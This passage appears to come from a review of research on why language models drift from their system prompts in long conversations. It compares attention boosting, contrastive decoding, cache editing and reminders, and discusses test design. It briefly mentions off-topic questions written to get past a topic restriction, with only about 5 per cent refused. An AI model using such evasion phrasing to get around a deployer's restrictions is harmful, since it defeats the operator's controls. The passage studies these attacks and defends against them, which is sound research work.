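That order is some evidence against the idea that falling attention explains the drift. Split-softmax multiplies the prompt's attention weights by the largest factor when the prompt's share of attention is lowest, so one might expect its advantage to be greatest late in a conversation. Repetition adds a fresh copy of the instruction near the current position, which may help against the other speaker's recent text in a way that extra attention to a distant prompt does not. However, the two methods were matched on how much accuracy they lost, not on how much attention they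 gave the instruction, so the comparison doesn't settle whether falling attention explains the drift.

Zeng and colleagues report that attention boosting improves instruction-following over prompting alone, but doesn't guarantee that the model follows the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. They tested a related version that also reduces attention to the user's conflicting instruction. With this version, 58 to 79 per cent of replies followed the system instruction, on conflicts where few had before.

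### Keeping a model in French

Xiang tested whether boosting the prompt changes behaviour as well as hidden states. He gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the system prompt "answer only in French" and had it write 2,048 tokens. Without a boost, 31 per cent of its outputs were entirely in French. With the length-dependent boost at s = 0.5, 94 per cent were. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84 per cent without a boost and between 94 and 100 per cent with every boost tested, including a constant one of the same average size.

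Some of this success is misleading, because the boosted outputs often discussed the instruction. In the larger model, the share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent. Nearly all the boosted outputs were entirely in French, so much of this commentary must have been in French, and a language detector would count it as perfect adherence. The forced length made the problem worse, since the model often finished its story early and filled the remaining space. The constant boost produced less of this commentary.

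A second experiment avoided the forced length. The user asked in English for the next chapter of a story over eight turns, and the model could end each reply when it liked. Xiang ran 32 conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in each condition:

| Boost | Replies in French, last three turns | Conversations in French throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.87 | 78% |
| Length-dependent, s = 0.1 | 0.90 | 84% |
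| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 84% |
| Length-dependent, s = 0.25 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 88% |

The range in the top row covers all turns after the first. The boosted replies were about 10 per cent shorter but no more repetitive, and commentary on the instruction appeared mostly in the first reply.

With 32 conversations, 78 per cent is 25 and 91 per cent is 29, so the strongest boost kept four more conversations in French. The two stronger boosts differ by one conversation. Xiang calls the improvement a trend and concludes that the model benefits from extra attention to the instruction, whatever the shape of the boost.

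If dilution caused the drift, a boost that grows with context length to cancel it should eventually work better than a constant one. But the two boosts differ little over eight turns. For a 20-token prompt at s = 0.25, the length-dependent boost multiplies the prompt's weights by about 2.2 at position 500 and 3.8 at position 4,000, while a matched constant would stay between those values. Distinguishing their effects would take many more conversations, and much longer ones.

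### Contrasting two prompts

Contrastive decoding leaves the inside of the model alone and changes only its output scores. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". If z(sys) and z(def) are the two sets of logits, the next token comes from

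softmax( z(sys) + α [z(sys) − z(def)] )

At α = 0 this is ordinary generation. Classifier-free guidance has the same form, but in Li and colleagues' version the comparison run has no system prompt.

Suppose the French instruction gives "Vous" a probability of 0.6 and "You" 0.4, while the default prompt gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The formula makes each token's new probability proportional to p(sys)^(1+α) / p(def)^α. At α = 1 this gives 0.36/0.1 = 3.6 for "Vous" and 0.16/0.9 = 0.18 for "You", so the probability of "Vous" rises from 0.6 to 0.95.

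The same arithmetic can promote nonsense. A stray token might have a probability of 0.2 per cent under the French instruction and 0.001 per cent under the default. Its probability rises to about 10 per cent at α = 1 and 79 per cent at α = 2, because the formula boosts tokens by the ratio of their probabilities under the two prompts, however unlikely they are. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tests a safeguard called a plausibility mask, which excludes tokens whose probability is below some fraction of the top token's. It also compares the system prompt with a copy that lacks only the rules, so that the difference reflects the rules and not the rest of the prompt.

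Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At α = 1, strict accuracy on IFEval rose by 8.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 1.1 to 2.5 points in the other four. At α = 2, those four scored below their starting accuracy. The effects were much larger when the prompt asked for behaviour unlike a helpful assistant's. When Qwen2.5-14B was told to play a student who is bad at mathematics, it still answered 91 per cent of questions correctly. This fell to 31.5 per cent at α = 1 and 11 per cent at α = 2. Its accuracy also fell when it was told to play a good student, from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent at α = 2.

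Another test asked models to answer only questions within a given field. At α = 1, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61 per cent of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18, but accepted only 73 per cent of legitimate ones, down from 99. Contrasting the prompt with an explicitly over-helpful one worked better. At α = 3, the model refused 63 per cent of ordinary off-topic questions and still accepted 96 per cent of legitimate ones. But it refused only 5 per cent of off-topic questions written to get past the restriction.

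These gains came without a long conversation, so a system prompt can evidently be too weak from the first reply when it conflicts with the model's training.

The formula may also explain why guidance faded so quickly in Li and colleagues' conversations. Both runs read the same earlier text, so z(sys) − z(def) contains only what the prompt still contributes by the direct and relay paths. Guidance therefore only scales the influence that remains. If the prompt raises "Vous" by 3 logits relative to "You" at the start of a conversation, α = 1 adds another 3, but if that effect has shrunk to 0.5 by the eighth round, it adds only 0.5. Li and colleagues didn't measure this difference by round, though it would be easy to do.

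### Editing the cached values

Zeng and colleagues' method rescales the cached value vectors once, before the reply begins, so generation runs at almost normal speed. Changing the attention weights at every step made generation 2.4 times slower.

The method is also cleaner as an experiment. Extra attention to the system prompt automatically takes weight from the user's message, so any improvement could come from either change. Scaling a value vector changes only what that token contributes. The researchers could therefore strengthen one instruction and weaken the other separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when they edited whole messages instead of just the conflicting instructions:

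| System values | User values | Replies following the system, per cent | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 6.8 | 66.1 |
| × 3.5 | unchanged | 42.5 | 64.2 |
| × 3.5 | × 0.75 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| × 3.5 | × 0.25 | 82.9 | 57.6 |

Strengthening the system prompt alone produced a little under half of the full gain. The rest required weakening the user's message, so these failures depend on both the weakness of the system prompt and the strength of the competing instruction. Since the user's message usually contains the task, weakening it also hurts task performance, and the MMLU score dropped by 8.5 points at the strongest setting.

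The edit tends to make the model follow whichever instruction the researchers strengthen. It doesn't repair a sense of rank inside the model, because the researchers decide which instruction ranks higher. Zeng and colleagues tested this on prompts in which a chief executive and an intern made incompatible demands. When they strengthened the intern's demand instead of the chief executive's, the share of replies that followed the chief executive fell from 42.1 to 14.9 per cent.

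The method also helps with some kinds of instruction more than others. On IHEval, compliance with formatting rules rose from 14.5 to 77.1 per cent in single-turn prompts, but success at withholding protected information rose only from 11.3 to 19.4 per cent, and conflicts involving tools barely improved. When the system and user instructions agreed, the average score fell by 2 points, and scores on the safety tasks fell by 7 to 9 points.

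### Restating the instruction

A developer without access to a model's internals can still remind the model of its instructions. Leins and colleagues compared five kinds of reminder in their conversations with a simulated student with ADHD. One repeated the full persona, and another told the model in two sentences to remember the persona in its system prompt. Each came either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or whenever the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value.

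For the last kind, a separate monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and wrote a short instruction about what to correct. All reminders applied to the student's next reply only and then disappeared from the context. Every group began with an average score between 26 and 28:

| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Decline per rating | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
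| None | – | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Two sentences | fixed | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences | triggered | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona | fixed | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona | triggered | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Written by the monitor | triggered | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear overall benefit. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, since the triggered versions of the two standard reminders typically fired four or five times and the scheduled versions three times.

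The two-sentence reminder is the most revealing because it contains no information about the persona, so it can work only if the model still has access to the original description. Its modest success suggests that part of the drift is a failure to apply instructions that remain available, but its effect was not statistically significant for the milder of the two personas.

The monitor's 87 per cent calls for more caution because the monitoring model saw the student's scores on the same 18 questionnaire items that the judges used to measure success, and it told the student which behaviours to show more or less of. This new guidance was aimed at the test and would probably raise the score even if the original prompt had lost none of its influence. The researchers also used this kind of instruction only with triggered timing, and they call the result exploratory.

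Even the standard reminders may not have slowed the underlying decline. They began after the second rating, where the fitted slope also begins. A reminder that raised every later score by the same amount would flatten that slope without changing how fast the persona fades between reminders. In the scheduled conditions, the score held roughly steady over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by about 5 points over those that didn't, although the intervals without reminders include the steep initial drop. This pattern looks like a temporary lift, which would also fit Robinette and colleagues' finding that repeating an instruction raises compliance at every length but doesn't slow the decline in compliance.

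*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps lasting instructions in a separate store. The system uses keyword rules and a small language model to find user messages such as "Keep all your responses under 200 words", and places them at the front of the context for every later reply. For the rest of the history, it compresses each of the model's earlier replies into a few vectors and compares each past exchange with the current question. It then restores the full text of the most relevant exchanges, keeps the compressed form of moderately relevant ones and drops the others.

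With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model, Rhea scored 1.04 points higher than strong alternatives on a 10-point scale, as judged by GPT-4. Conversations in one of its benchmarks average more than 60 turns. Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to instructions getting lost among the model's own errors and redundant text. They report that both the store and the filter are necessary.

The store sits at the start of the context, where a system prompt already is, so closeness to the reply can't explain the gain. The filter shortens the context and removes old replies, including any that broke the instruction, and Robinette and colleagues showed how much damage such replies can do. Rhea also fine-tunes the model to read the compressed vectors. The overall improvement is therefore not evidence that instructions fade because of where they are stored. For an ordinary system prompt, the filter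 might matter more than the store.

### From remedy to cause

If strengthening the prompt's influence restores adherence, this shows that the extra influence is enough to change the model's behaviour, but not that a loss of influence caused the drift. Suppose a model stays in French as long as the push from its instruction exceeds the push towards English. At the start these are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. Later the margin is zero, either because the instruction's push has fallen to 1 or because several English messages have raised the push towards English to 3. Adding 2 to the instruction's push restores the original margin in both cases.

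The single-turn results support this possibility. Contrastive decoding, edited cache values and Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering vector all raised compliance in prompts with a single user message, where there were no earlier turns over which the instruction's influence could fade. On IHEval, Zeng and colleagues' edit raised compliance with formatting rules by 63 points in single-turn prompts and 44 points in multi-turn ones. Compliance before the edit was no lower in the multi-turn prompts, so the edit wasn't reversing any visible drift.

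A test of the causal claim therefore has to compare the benefit at different lengths. If the prompt's influence shrinks, restoring it should help more at turn 50 than at turn 1:

[boosted − unboosted at turn 50] − [boosted − unboosted at turn 1] > 0

This is best calculated in logits, because a model that already follows the instruction 98 per cent of the time has almost no room to improve in percentage terms. Li and colleagues have results for each round but used them mainly to compare methods. Xiang doesn't report how the boosts affected French in the first turn of the longer conversations. Leins and colleagues started their reminders too late to measure an early benefit, and Dong and colleagues didn't test long conversations.

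A placebo would show whether the prompt's content matters. Xiang's hidden-state experiment used an equal boost to other text as a placebo, but the French experiments had none. In the French experiments, the boost also drew attention away from the user's English messages, which might have helped by itself. Li and colleagues have no placebo for split-softmax. Zeng and colleagues edited random heads, which tests the choice of heads but not the choice of text. For reminders, a placebo would be a neutral message of the same length in the same place, which none of Leins and colleagues' six conditions included.

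Comparing an intervention with a matched constant boost tests whether dilution in particular is responsible. Of these studies, only Xiang's adherence tests included this comparison. Split-softmax should be compared in the same way, since a fixed multiplier might work just as well.

A more direct experiment would create the supposed cause instead of removing it. Researchers could measure how far attention to the prompt falls by turn 50, then impose the same reduction at turn 2 of a new conversation. If the model drifted as much as it normally does by turn 50, the loss of attention would be enough to explain the drift. If it kept answering in French, the cause would have to be something else that accumulates over those turns, such as the user's English or the model's own mistakes.
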